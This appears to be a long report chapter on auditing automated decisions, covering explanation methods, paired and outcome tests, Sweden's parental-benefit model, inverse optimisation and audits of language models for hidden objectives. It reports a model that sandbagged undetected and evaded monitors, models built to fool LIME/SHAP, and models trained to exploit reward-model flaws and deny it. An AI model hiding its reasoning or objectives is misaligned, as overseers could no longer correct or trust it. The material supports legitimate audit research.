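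Faithfulness may also change from one model to the next. Developers read chains of thought to catch misbehaviour, and they call a model *monitorable* to the extent that this works. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (3 September 2026) reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what appears in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past the company's monitors on sabotage tasks.

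OpenAI stresses that it told the model to evade monitoring in most of these tests. It found no sign of reasoning hidden in innocent-looking text, and it found Astra less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions. However, the decline also appeared in OpenAI's standard tests, not just in those that encouraged evasion, according to a passage from the model's system card quoted in the blog post *Astra is hard to monitor*. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

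### Checking the stated reasons

*Position* (2026) suggests changing the factor presented as decisive in the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies. If the town's model gave incomplete income details as its reason for flagging a file, an auditor could complete the details and run the file again. If the model still flagged it, the stated reason wasn't decisive.

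This test catches false reasons better than missing ones. In the loan example, improving the applicant's debt-to-income ratio might well have turned the refusal into an approval. The model's explanation would then have passed, even though it left out the sentence about religion, which also affected the decision. To find the missing reason, somebody has to think to change that sentence too.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automate this search with a program that finds unexpected behaviour in a model's responses, proposes causes, and tests each one by editing the prompt. In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a piece of code, and in 26 of 30 attempts it misstated the range of numbers the code could produce. The code used the names "max" and "min" misleadingly. When the program replaced them with "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts.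 Such an investigation costs about one or two dollars, so an authority could afford to run many.

The researchers also trained models to predict whether a given edit would change their own behaviour. The models improved even on kinds of prompts they had not seen in training. Training them to explain their behaviour in their own words gave weaker and mixed results. A model that predicts its own behaviour well could help a caseworker, but Karvonen and colleagues point out that anyone with access to the model can make the edit and see whether the behaviour changes.

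### When the explainer is under review

Developers looking for a fault in their own model want explanations that reveal it. An authority defending a decision has the opposite interest, and Bordt and colleagues argue that this difference determines how much an explanation is worth. The authority can choose the type of model, the explanation method, its settings and the comparison group, and each choice can be defensible. The town can leave the paper form out of its letter without lying, either by comparing the applicant with others who applied on paper or by writing only about the payslip.

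A small calculation shows how weak this evidence is. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the town's model relies on something improper. If the model is sound, the town's explanation will certainly look acceptable. If it isn't, the town can still find an acceptable explanation 95 per cent of the time. After reading one, the judge should put the chance of a fault at

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.95}{0.2 \times 0.95 + 0.8 \times 1} \approx 0.19$$

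The explanation has barely changed the chance of a fault. If an independent examiner ran a test that a faulty model would pass only 10 per cent of the time, a pass would reduce that chance to about 2 per cent.

A dishonest developer can also design a model to mislead the explanation method. LIME and SHAP score altered copies of a file, many of which don't look like real applications. In 2020 Slack and colleagues showed that a developer could build a model that recognises the unrealistic copies and scores them fairly while discriminating against real people, so that the explanation describes the fair behaviour. Aïvodji and colleagues studied what they called "fairwashing", in which an organisation presents a simple, fair-looking model as an explanation of an unfair one. Bordt and colleagues think a code review could in principle catch some deliberate tricks like these. It would be much harder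 to object to a developer who had merely picked the most flattering of several standard explanation methods.

Their remedy is for examiners to test the system directly. An examiner can check whether an explanation matches the system only if she can submit files and see the results. She can then also choose her own files and look for discrimination without using the authority's explanations. The 2026 work on language models supports this approach, since those researchers also learned what had influenced an answer by editing the prompt.

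Bordt and colleagues go a little too far when they call explanations useless at that point. An explanation can commit the authority to a claim that others can check, though some kinds do this better than others. If the town writes that the applicant would have scored 0.3 with a payslip, an examiner can show whether that is true by submitting one file. But the town can defend a claim that the paper form contributed nothing by pointing to its choice of baseline. A regulator that expects disputes should therefore prefer counterfactuals or set the baseline itself.

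The best argument for explanations is that they help people find errors in their own data. In an example from Wachter and colleagues, a lender tells an applicant that it refused her because her income was £30,000, and that it would have accepted her at £45,000. If she earns £46,000, she knows the lender has the wrong figure. She can check this against her payslips without trusting the lender or understanding its model. Similarly, if SASSA had told grant applicants which deposits put them over the limit, the applicant with a cousin's loan would have known what to dispute.

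Wachter and colleagues argue for this benefit but did not test how often people would find errors this way. An applicant may also receive a counterfactual that doesn't mention the faulty entry. If the town recorded her online form as a paper one, a letter about the missing payslip would not help her discover the mistake. The town could fix this by listing every value it used alongside the explanation.

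Even then, she could only correct her own file. She couldn't tell whether the model treated other people who applied on paper the same way. Wachter and colleagues accept this limit, and write that large-scale statistical analysis is generally better for uncovering systematic bias than explanations of individual decisions.

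## Inferring the objective from the decisions

Someone who has neither the model nor an explanation they trust may still be able to get the decisions. If the town released a list of the applications it checked and what its inspectors found, a journalist could infer what the town appears to be trying to achieve. Simple methods compare how a system treats different groups of people, and more ambitious ones estimate a formula for its objective. All these methods rely on assumptions about what the decision-maker knew and what else it could have done, and changing these assumptions can change the answer.

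### Two files that differ in one respect

In a *paired test*, someone submits two files that are identical except for one attribute and compares the results. Reporters did this with Rotterdam's model file, but a tester only needs a way to submit files and see the results. If the system is a fixed formula, a single pair shows whether the attribute matters for that file.

Officials would notice if they received the same story repeatedly under different names, so a tester can send it to many officials and vary the name between them. *Likabehandling i kontrollfunktionen* (2023) describes two such surveys by IAF, the inspectorate that oversees Swedish unemployment insurance. IAF sent questions about fictitious jobseekers to employment officers and to the staff who check whether jobseekers meet their obligations. Because it drew the name in each question at random, the jobseekers' circumstances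 could not explain a consistent difference in treatment between names.

Officials also disagree with each other for no particular reason, so a tester needs many pairs. Suppose the tester sends the town's caseworkers 200 pairs, each with one paper form and one online form. In 150 pairs, both forms get the same result. In the other 50, caseworkers flag only the paper form 35 times and only the online form 15 times. If the type of form made no difference, the split would be about 25 to 25, and a split at least as uneven as 35 to 15 would occur less than 1% of the time.

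A system can pass a paired test and still treat two groups very differently. If the town's model doesn't use gender, changing the gender on a file will never change the score. The model might still flag twice as many women as men because it penalises part-time work.

### Who turns out to have done wrong

An *outcome test*, which requires no access to the system, compares how often flagged people in different groups turn out to have done wrong. Suppose a town's inspectors find errors in 30 of 100 checks on group A and in 10 of 100 checks on group B. If the town only wanted to find errors, it could probably find more by moving some checks from B to A. Either it wants something besides finding errors, or it is mistaken about B.

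The argument applies to the least suspicious people the town checks, because those are the checks it would move, so an average over everyone it checks can mislead. Suppose the town checks every application with at least a 20 per cent chance of being wrong. Of those checked in group A, half have a 20 per cent chance and half have an 80 per cent chance, so the town finds 50 errors per 100 checks. In group B, half have a 20 per cent chance and half have a 40 per cent chance, so it finds 30. The outcome test suggests that the town needed less evidence to investigate people in B, although it applied the same standard to everyone. Statisticians call this problem *infra-marginality*. An auditor can avoid it by comparing only cases near the threshold, but needs the scores to do so.

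An outcome test can also miss a problem. When the town sent all its checks to group B, a few extra checks on A would have found errors just as often, so the test would have shown nothing wrong. An auditor also needs to investigate some people at random to measure how common errors are among those the system does not select.

### Sweden's parental benefit

Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet had such a random sample when they examined a system at Sweden's Social Insurance Agency. The agency used machine learning to choose which parents to investigate among those claiming a benefit for time off work with a sick child. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine* describes three years of refused requests. The agency would not release the code, the inputs or the number of people the model had flagged, arguing that fraudsters could use the information.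 As an experiment, the reporters asked for figures the agency had already published in its annual reports, and it said they were confidential.

The reporters got their data from the ISF, a public body that supervises the agency. In 2018 the ISF had concluded that the model did not treat people equally, and it released the data behind that conclusion. The data recorded whether each of 6,129 investigations from 2017 had found a mistake in the parent's application. The model had selected 5,082 of these cases, and the agency had selected the other 1,047 at random.

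The reporters used the random cases to estimate each group's share of all applicants and how often people in each group made mistakes, whether or not the model suspected them. They could then estimate how many applicants in each group had made no mistake, and what share of those the model had wrongly flagged. They could not have worked out either figure from the model's selections alone. The table compares the groups, with 1 meaning no difference.

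| Comparison | Flagged | Wrongly flagged, among people with no mistakes | Share of flags that found a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women against men | over 1.5 | over 1.7 | 0.93 |
| Foreign against Swedish background | almost 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.20 |
| No degree against degree | 3.31 | over 3 | 1.19 |
| Income below against above the median | 2.97 | over 3 | 1.09 |

The last column shows the outcome test, which gives the opposite result from the other columns for three of the four groups. Investigators found mistakes more often among flagged people with a foreign background than among flagged people with a Swedish background. The outcome test alone would suggest that the model flagged people with a foreign background on slightly stronger grounds. Yet among people who had made no mistake, those with a foreign background were 2.4 times as likely to face an investigation as those with a Swedish background.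 The two results are compatible because the outcome test measures the share of flagged people who had made mistakes, while the second result compares the shares of people without mistakes who were investigated.

The case for bias is strongest for women. The random cases showed that women made no more mistakes than men, but the model flagged them over 1.5 times as often and was right about them slightly less often. Even so, a system designed only to find mistakes might flag women more. For example, a group of 1,000 women and a group of 1,000 men might each include 100 people whose applications contain mistakes. The records might let a model identify 300 women and 200 men who each have a 20 per cent chance of having made a mistake, with everyone else less likely to have made one. If the model flags those 500 people, it flags women 1.5 times as often as men and is right equally often about both.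 It also sends investigators to 240 women and 160 men who did nothing wrong.

The model's slightly lower accuracy for women is only weak evidence against this explanation, since infra-marginality could produce a gap of that size. The reporters would have needed the model or the individual scores to settle the matter. They also couldn't examine combinations of characteristics, such as women with a foreign background, because the data came in separate versions that they couldn't merge.

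What investigators count as wrongdoing also matters. The data recorded mistakes without distinguishing accidents from fraud, but the agency sent the people with the highest scores to investigators who look for intent. When estimating fraud, the agency counted any application with two or more wrongly paid days as fraudulent, which covered nearly a quarter of the applications with mistakes. A threshold of four days would have covered just over 6 per cent. The table may therefore count a flag as successful when a parent had only miscounted.

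Lighthouse Reports found that the model would have passed the agency's own test of equal treatment. A group passes the first step if its share of the flagged cases is more than half and less than double its share of the random cases, and the two shares differ by no more than 30 percentage points. Men made up 44 per cent of the random cases, so their share of the flagged cases could fall to just over 22 per cent, with about 3.5 women flagged for every man. Only groups that fail this step go on to the second, a weak outcome test that allows a gap of 10 percentage points between a group's share of the flags and its share of the mistakes found. If women made up two thirds of the people flagged, men would fail the second step only if flags on men were correct about 1.5 times as often as flags on women.

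The agency had rejected the ISF's conclusions, but it did not dispute the reporters' results or methods. It replied that a wrongly flagged person suffers no disadvantage, because a human investigator always makes the final decision. This is unconvincing because, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Sweden's Suspicion Machine*, payments can be delayed during an investigation. The agency also said that its models were more accurate than random selection. That may be true, but it doesn't address the complaint, because a more accurate model can still wrongly flag applicants in some groups far more often than in others.

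In June 2025 the Swedish data protection authority, IMY, opened an inquiry. The agency told IMY in September that it had stopped using the model just over a month earlier, and IMY closed the case in November because the model was no longer running. In Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*, the agency says it withdrew the model to assess its compliance with the EU's AI Act. It had no plans to bring the model back, because employers now send it data on absences. Such data can show whether a parent was really off work, which a risk score can only estimate.

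### Weights implied by a ranking

Authorities also rank people when distributing benefits. A programme may put one group first because that group gains more from it, or because the programme gives more weight to that group's gains. *What Do Policies Value?* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) developed a method for telling these explanations apart.

Suppose the town has one grant and two applicants. A would gain 10 from it and B would gain 4, measured on the same scale. Let $w_A$ and $w_B$ be the weights the town gives to their gains. If it ranks B first, then

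$$4\,w_B > 10\,w_A \quad\text{which means}\quad \frac{w_B}{w_A} > 2.5$$

so the town must weight B's gains more than 2.5 times as heavily as A's. If it ranks A first, the ratio is below 2.5. That is compatible with equal weights, and even with weighting B twice as heavily. Putting the person who gains least first therefore reveals much more than putting the person who gains most first. More comparisons narrow the range. If the town puts B ahead of A but behind someone just like A who would gain 11, the ratio must lie between 2.5 and 2.75.

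Björkegren and colleagues' full model allows for several kinds of gain. The value of treating household $i$, as implied by the policy, is

$$\Delta S_i = w(x_i)\cdot\left(\sum_j b_j\,\Delta v_{ij} + a\right)$$

Here $\Delta v_{ij}$ is how much the programme changes outcome $j$ for the household, such as its consumption or its children's health, and $b_j$ is the value the policy puts on that outcome. The term $a$ is the value it puts on treating a household regardless of the effects. The welfare weight $w$ depends on characteristics $x_i$, such as income. The extra terms greatly affect what a ranking implies about the welfare weights. If the town values giving anyone the grant at 20, then ranking B first implies only that $24\,w_B > 30\,w_A$, so B's weight need only exceed 1.25 times A's.

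The method has two steps. Researchers first estimate how much each household gains, ideally from an experiment. They then look for the values of $w$, $b$ and $a$ that make the actual ranking most probable, allowing for some random error. In the model, the chance that household $i$ ranks above household $k$ is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\Delta S_i-\Delta S_k)}}$$

so a household with a slightly higher value often loses out, but one with a much higher value rarely does.

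The second step needs an *exclusion restriction*, the assumption that some characteristics affect how much a household gains but not its weight. Suppose gains depend only on income, and the weights may also depend on income. If a policy puts poor households first, either larger gains or larger weights could explain it, and more data would not show which. Now suppose gains also depend on how many women aged 20 to 34 live in a household, and there is no reason for the weights to depend on this number. Researchers can then compare households that have the same weight but gain different amounts. If the ones that gain more rank higher, the policy is responding to gains.

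Björkegren and colleagues applied the method to PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that began in 1997 and paid poor families about 20 US dollars a month on average. Officials ranked households by a poverty score. They randomly chose 320 villages to start in 1998 and 186 to wait until 2000, so researchers could measure the programme's effects by comparing the two groups.

Björkegren and colleagues found that the programme did not give indigenous households a higher welfare weight, even though it ranked them much higher than otherwise similar households. Indigenous households also gained much more from the programme, especially in consumption, so their high ranking was not evidence of favouritism. After accounting for these gains, the main estimate of their welfare weight was about 17 per cent lower than that of other households. The programme did give extra weight to households that were poorer,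 larger or headed by someone with less education.

It is safer to conclude that the ranking exaggerates the programme's favouritism towards indigenous households than that the programme disfavoured them. Their weight became positive in some alternative versions of the analysis, such as the one that measured gains in pesos instead of in proportion to what a household already consumed. Even then, it was smaller relative to the other weights than the ranking alone would suggest.

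Official documents emphasised health and schooling, yet together they account for less than 1 per cent of the value that the ranking implies. Families decide how to spend the money, so in this model a weight of zero on an outcome means that the policy values it as much as the family does. The small share therefore doesn't mean that the programme ignored children's health. The weight on consumption was clearly positive, which suggests that the policy valued consumption more than the families did.

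Nobody at PROGRESA had to hold any of these values. Officials classified households as poor or not by their income, then fitted a formula that predicted the classification from characteristics such as housing materials and occupation. The weights describe the formula's results, so they are an objective in the behavioural sense. The programme's managers could still use them. *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) reports that surveyed Mexican residents would give indigenous households somewhat more weight, and a manager who agreed could adjust the score. A revised score in 2003 implied a small positive weight for these households.

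The researchers suggest that campaign groups could carry out such a "value audit" without an authority's permission. But the groups would need to know how much different people gain, and few authorities run experiments to find out. In the hospital case, nobody had measured how much the care programme would help each patient, so an outsider could not have separated each patient's gain from the weight the algorithm gave that patient.

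### From behaviour to a reward

PROGRESA's ranking involved one decision per household. Inferring the objective of a system whose actions affect what it can do next requires *inverse reinforcement learning*. This method looks for a reward that the observed behaviour would maximise, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and learns a policy. Engineers use it when they can demonstrate a task more easily than they can define success, as with flying a helicopter in changing weather.

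Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the mathematics in 2000. Let $Q_R(s,a)$ be the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then goes back to its usual policy $\pi$, when the reward is $R$. The policy is the best possible one for $R$ if no single departure from it would pay:

$$Q_R(s,\pi(s)) \ge Q_R(s,a) \quad\text{for every state } s \text{ and action } a$$

Many different rewards would make the observed actions optimal. Doubling any such reward gives another, and a reward of zero for everything also qualifies because it makes all actions equally good. Ng and Russell therefore proposed preferring simple rewards under which the observed actions beat the alternatives by a wide margin. This gives a definite answer, but the preferences for simplicity and a wide margin come from the researcher, not from evidence about the agent.

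Rewards that look quite different can also lead to the same behaviour. Say the town gives a program 100 points for every wrong payment it stops. A second version gives the same 100 points, adds 50 whenever the program opens an investigation and subtracts 50 whenever it closes one. If every investigation closes eventually and later points count as much as earlier ones, the extra points always cancel out. The second version seems to reward investigating people for its own sake, but a program would behave identically under both. More generally, one can choose any number $\Phi(s)$ for each state and define

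$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. When the rewards are added up over time, each $\Phi$ cancels except the one for the starting state, which the agent's actions can't affect.

Joar Skalse and colleagues worked out which changes to a reward cannot be detected from each of several kinds of data, even in unlimited amounts. Perfect behaviour is less informative than imperfect behaviour with a known pattern of errors. An official who always picks the better of two options reveals only which one she prefers. If her errors follow the formula used for PROGRESA, choosing A over B 73 per cent of the time means that A is worth 1 unit more to her, and choosing it 95 per cent of the time means that it is worth about 3 units more. An auditor who assumes the wrong pattern of errors will also miscalculate these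 amounts.

An auditor needn't worry about the two versions of the points system, because they lead to the same actions in all circumstances. The danger comes from rewards that lead to the same actions only in the conditions observed so far, like the payslip and paper rules on the town's old files. A program that maximises all money recovered and one that maximises only the recovery of money that was owed will choose the same people as long as nobody repays money they don't owe. To tell the programs apart, the auditor has to submit files about people who owe nothing but would probably pay if asked.

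If an auditor can list possible objectives, well-chosen tests can shorten the list quickly. When each test rules out half the remaining candidates, three tests reduce eight candidates to one. That last candidate may still be wrong, because the list may not have included the real objective.

### Bad aims and bad judgement

We have assumed so far that the decision-maker is fairly good at getting what it wants. In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed that without this assumption, behaviour alone is not enough to infer the reward. They described behaviour $\pi$ as the output of a planner $p$ that turns a reward $R$ into actions, so that $\pi = p(R)$. An observer sees only $\pi$, and many pairs of planner and reward produce it. For example, an agent that skilfully pursues a goal behaves exactly like one that pursues the opposite goal and always picks the worst action for it.

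A less extreme version could easily arise in the town. Suppose officials keep checking people who recently moved house, although only 10 per cent of movers' applications are wrong, compared with 20 per cent of everyone else's. If the officials know these figures, they must consider a wrong payment to a mover at least twice as important to catch as one to anyone else. But if they believe 30 per cent of movers' applications are wrong, they may care about all wrong payments equally. Their decisions depend only on how important they think an error is to catch, multiplied by how likely they think it is, so we can't tell from the decisions alone whether the officials are prejudiced against movers or misinformed.

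Armstrong and Mindermann proved that choosing the simplest explanation of a system's decisions isn't enough to identify its objective, because some absurd explanations, such as that its goal is to do whatever it does, are about as simple as the sensible one.

The difference between a bad aim and bad judgement matters in court because an improper purpose and a failure to make enough inquiries are separate grounds of challenge. Judge Twala inferred a bad aim when he treated the South African bank check as a way to cut the number of recipients, not just as a poor measure of income.

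Evidence about what officials believe can show whether their decisions reflect mistaken beliefs or their real objective. An auditor could look for a memo that estimates how often movers' applications are wrong, or give the officials the correct figures and see whether they change whom they check. If they don't, ignorance is a poor explanation for their decisions.

A scoring system can be easier to diagnose than an official because its score records the estimate separately from the rule for acting on it. If the model gives movers scores that are too high and the town applies one threshold to everyone, the fault is in the estimate. If the scores are accurate but the town checks movers at a lower threshold, the town has chosen to treat them differently. The Swedish reporters had the outcomes but not the scores, so they couldn't tell these cases apart.

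### A factory with known constraints

*Inverse optimisation*, a close relative of inverse reinforcement learning, works best when researchers already know what the decision-maker could have done. *Uncovering expert objectives in production planning via inverse optimization* (Dixit, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) applied it to a plant owned by the chemical company Dow. The plant makes eight products in a fixed order on a single production unit. Planners decide how long to spend on each product, subject to limits on stock and on the length of each round of production. Because the researchers knew these constraints, they could compare the planners' choices with plans that the planners had rejected.

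They interviewed a planner and drew up a list of seven things that the planners might be trying to keep low. These were the cost of storing stock, four kinds of departure from target stock levels, rounds of unusual length, and gaps in production. They assumed that the planners minimised a weighted sum of the seven and looked for the weights. For any set of weights $c$, the loss for an actual plan $x_i$ is

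$$\epsilon_i = c^\top x_i - \min_{x \in \mathcal{S}_i} c^\top x$$

where $\mathcal{S}_i$ contains every plan that was possible at the time. The loss is how much worse the planner's choice was than the best available plan, judged by those weights. The software guesses some weights, searches for plans that would have beaten the planners' own, adjusts the weights to make those plans look less attractive, and repeats. The researchers also have to rule out setting every weight to zero, which would make every plan look perfect.

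The researchers used 50 past plans to find the weights and 20 to test them. Storage cost received a weight of zero, although it was the only item on the list with a known price. A model that minimised storage cost alone predicted far less stock than the planners kept. The planners seemed to care most about avoiding shortages, and also about keeping the length of each round consistent.

The researchers turned their results into 11 claims about how planners think and put them to an expert planner, who agreed with nine. The planner confirmed, for instance, that nobody calculates storage costs when making a plan. The planner's agreement is better evidence than accurate predictions alone, but it is only one person's account.

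The two rejected claims show how the method can go wrong. The weights suggested that planners balance gaps in production against stock levels, but the planner said they almost never stop the plant on purpose. The past plans contained a few short gaps, perhaps for reasons outside the model, and the method had to treat these gaps as choices. The weights also suggested that planners pay more attention to stock at the end of a product's run than at the start, but the planner said the opposite was closer to the truth. When the researchers let the weights change over the course of a plan, this result reversed and matched the planner's account.

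The problem of separating aims from beliefs also came up at the plant. A high weight on avoiding shortages of one product might mean the product is important to the company. Dixit and colleagues point out that it might also mean forecasts for the product are usually too low, so planners keep more of it in stock to compensate.

Planners also make mistakes, and the method doesn't remove them. Kitaoka (2026), in *Outperformance Inverse Optimization*, notes that when decisions fall short of the best available, standard methods learn "compromise weights" fitted to make the mistakes look sensible. Kitaoka instead looks for weights that lead to decisions at least as good as the observed ones in every respect. This approach could help the town design a better system, but an auditor who wants to know what the current system optimises shouldn't use it, because it deliberately departs from what the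 decision-maker did.

Some decisions follow a rule of thumb more than a balance of costs. In *An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models of expert decision making*, Holani, Gupta and colleagues (2026) estimate the rules and the costs together. Their model gives the decision-maker a reward for following each candidate rule, and the size of the reward shows how much they would give up before breaking it. Including rules improved predictions in all three case studies, on shift assignment, production planning and delivery routes. An auditor could use the same approach to test whether the town's officials follow an unwritten rule such as "always check students". If the auditor included that rule among the candidates, the method would estimate how many likelier errors the officials pass over to follow it.

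## Auditing language models for hidden objectives

A benefits office makes one kind of decision, so an auditor can guess at rules such as "always check students". If the town replaced its scoring model with a general-purpose language model, which can also write letters and computer code, and asked it which applications to check, the methods described so far would still help, but they would be less useful.

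One reason is that there is no single label to inspect. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a very large collection of text. Most then use *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people compare pairs of answers and a second model, the *reward model*, learns to imitate their judgements. The reward model scores each answer and uses the difference between two scores to estimate the chance that a person would prefer one answer to the other, with the same formula as for PROGRESA's rankings. Further training makes the language model more likely to give high-scoring answers. An auditor with the records of every stage would find text, comparisons and scores, but no column that defines a suspicious application. The town's instruction to "select the applications most likely to contain a wrong payment" is only part of the model's input.

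A language model's behaviour also depends heavily on context. The town's model might handle almost every file sensibly and go wrong only when an applicant mentions a particular charity. An auditor who never submitted such a file would miss the fault.

Finally, paired tests assume that a system treats a test file like a real one. Amsterdam's formula could not tell them apart. A language model might recognise a test from details such as an applicant called Jane Doe whose rent is exactly €1,000, and answer differently.

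### Four teams and a model with a secret

Nobody knows the true objective of an ordinary language model, so it's hard to tell whether an audit has found it. Researchers get around this with an *auditing game*, in which one team trains a model to have a hidden objective and other teams try to find it. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a well-known game that Samuel Marks and colleagues ran at Anthropic, the developer of Claude.

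The training team invented 52 flaws that reward models might have, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. It taught Claude 3.5 Haiku that these flaws were real and trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five, as well as new flaws that it learned about only during testing. The only thing these behaviours have in common is that the model had learned that reward models score them highly. The objective of getting a high score from the reward model therefore predicts what the model will do in new cases, which a list of 47 habits would not. This is good evidence that the model had an objective, at least in the behavioural sense.

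At first the model readily admitted that it wanted high scores, so the researchers also trained it not to.

Four teams then investigated the model with different levels of access, and three also received a representative sample of its training data. After a period of open investigation, the organisers told each team about one of the 52 behaviours and asked what caused it and what else the model did for the same reason. To succeed, a team had to say that the model exploited systematic errors in reward models and list all 52 behaviours.

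The three teams with training data succeeded. By chatting with the model, auditors found many oddities, including a sushi recipe with chocolate, which the model vaguely explained as adding depth of flavour. When they asked it to rate its own personality, it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. When they gave it the opening of a private-looking note to continue, it sometimes wrote that it should avoid mentioning reward models. But the breakthrough came when teams found the small set of training documents that described the flaws. They could then read the full list, or ask the model for everything it had learned about the subject.

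The team without training data failed, which is weak evidence that an auditor should insist on seeing the data. The teams also differed in their access to the model, and if one of the four was bound to fail for some unrelated reason, there was a one in four chance that it would be this one. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from how the teams compared, and points out that real training data may not contain a small set of documents that explains everything wrong with a model.

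### Looking inside, and just searching

Some of the auditors used *interpretability* methods, which translate a model's internal computations into terms people can understand. At each word or word fragment, a language model's internal activity is a list of thousands of numbers, few of which correspond to a single idea. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate program that rewrites this list as a sum of a few *features*, which are more likely than the individual numbers to correspond to a single idea.

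Let $h$ be the list of numbers. The program has a large stock of features $d_1, d_2, \dots$, each a list of the same size with length 1, and gives each feature a strength $a_i$ of zero or more. In a common version, training looks for features and strengths that make this quantity small:

$$\Big\| h - \sum_i a_i d_i \Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i a_i$$

The first term penalises inaccuracy, and the second penalises the total strength of the features, which leaves most of them at zero. Suppose $h$ is $(3, 4)$ and the available features are $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. The program can reproduce $h$ exactly with 3 of the first feature and 4 of the second, at a penalty of $7\lambda$, or with 5 of the third, at a penalty of $5\lambda$. It uses the third feature alone because that penalty is lower. To find out what a feature means, researchers read the passages on which it is most active.

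The best team needed 90 minutes of one researcher's time. It gave the model a sentence describing the assistant as "an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and examined the features that became active. One feature responded to text about flaws in reward models, and the passages that activated it most led the team to the crucial documents.

To test whether this method was really extracting hidden knowledge from the model, the researchers compared it with *semantic search*, which ranks documents by how close they are in meaning to a query and does not examine the model. Searching the training data for the same sentence found the documents about reward models equally well, because both the sentence and the documents discuss AI systems behaving in unintended ways.

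The autoencoder did better than semantic search when the auditor had only a symptom of the hidden objective, such as a recipe for a chocolate omelette. A search for documents similar to that recipe finds other recipes. But the features active while the model was writing it included some about flaws in reward models, as well as some about cooking. The researchers switched the reward-model features on and off and showed that they caused the model to add the chocolate. Semantic search can show only what a model was trained on, and not all of that affects its behaviour. Still, Anthropic concludes that the work doesn't settle whether interpretability helps with audits in practice.

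An auditor of the town's model could use both methods if the supplier cooperated. Searching the training data for text about benefit claimants would be quick. If the auditor found something worrying, they could switch features on and off to test whether the model relies on that material when processing a file.

### A copy that anyone can examine

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B and released it with its training data in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (December 2025). Like the original, the copy exploited reward-model flaws that it had not been trained to exploit, but it was better at concealing its objective.

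Marks and colleagues had some success with two ways of eliciting information that the model tended not to reveal. They had it write the user's next message instead of its own reply, or complete a sentence that described the assistant in the third person. The first method revealed information about the reward-model flaws in 1.2 per cent of samples, and the second in 11.4 per cent. Even the lower rate is useful when many samples can be generated easily, because 100 samples have about a 70 per cent chance of including at least one that reveals something. On the copy, both rates fell to nearly zero.

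Sheshadri and colleagues then examined the copy with a sparse autoencoder and found a feature that became active whenever the copy exploited a flaw, whether it was adding needless decimal places, recommending films or urging people to vote. The feature also responded to the documents that described the flaws. An auditor who noticed both patterns might well suspect a common cause. But in the original Llama the feature responds mainly to scientific and technical text, such as chemistry terms, so its usual meaning would not have revealed the hidden objective. The researchers did not run an auditing game with the copy, and they say they don't know whether the feature would have helped an auditing team.

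The result is encouraging in one respect. This autoencoder was a standard tool built for the original Llama, whereas Marks and colleagues' was trained on the documents about reward models. An auditor is much more likely to have a standard tool.

### Fifty-six models and a software auditor

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human auditors with a language model that can start afresh each time, and gave it many more models to investigate.

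The researchers chose 14 behaviours, such as always flattering the user, agreeing with users who are wrong, and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They taught each behaviour in one of two ways, with documents that described it or with example conversations that showed it. They also trained the models not to confess to the behaviour, using a weaker or a stronger method. The combinations give $14 \times 2 \times 2 = 56$ models.

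The investigating agent was Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses. A run counted as a success if another language model judged that at least one guess matched the planted behaviour. The researchers ran each configuration 16 times on each model, for a total of 896 runs per configuration.

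| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, with a helper | 58.0% |
| Messages that the model writes in the user's place, with a helper | 53.2% |
| The opening words of the model's answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three techniques, without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| A set of ready-made test conversations | 30.9% |
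| Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The "helper" is another language model that writes many varied prompts, runs them and returns the results. Without it, the agent did no better than with chat alone. The three best tools are all black-box methods, although continuing raw text requires more than an ordinary chat window.

Five configurations gave the agent a white-box tool: the sparse autoencoder, the honesty steering, a second kind of steering, the *logit lens* or an *activation oracle*. The logit lens shows which words are most likely to be a model's output, judging from a point partway through its calculation. An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe another model's internal activity in words. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2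 to 46.9 per cent. They made almost no difference on the corresponding models that had learned from conversations. On models with the stronger training, they lowered the success rate by 3 to 4 percentage points.

The agent's success rate varied widely between behaviours. One model expressed scepticism about regulating AI whenever somebody raised specific legislation. With chat alone, the agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. It succeeded in 8 runs with the sparse autoencoder, which showed activity related to AI governance and criticism of government and so prompted the agent to ask about AI policy. It succeeded in 14 runs with the activation oracle and 15 with raw text and a helper.

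Another model gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic. None of the white-box tools helped to find this. When the model wrote messages in the user's place, however, the imaginary users kept saying that they worked at Anthropic. This led the agent to compare how the model treated people from different companies, which was in effect a paired test. The agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 on another.

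### When the evidence is there and the agent misses it

Some tools produced evidence of the planted behaviour, but the agent failed to use it. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the *tool-to-agent gap*. Sometimes the agent ignored the tool. For example, it never gave the model raw text to continue in two thirds of the runs where it could have.

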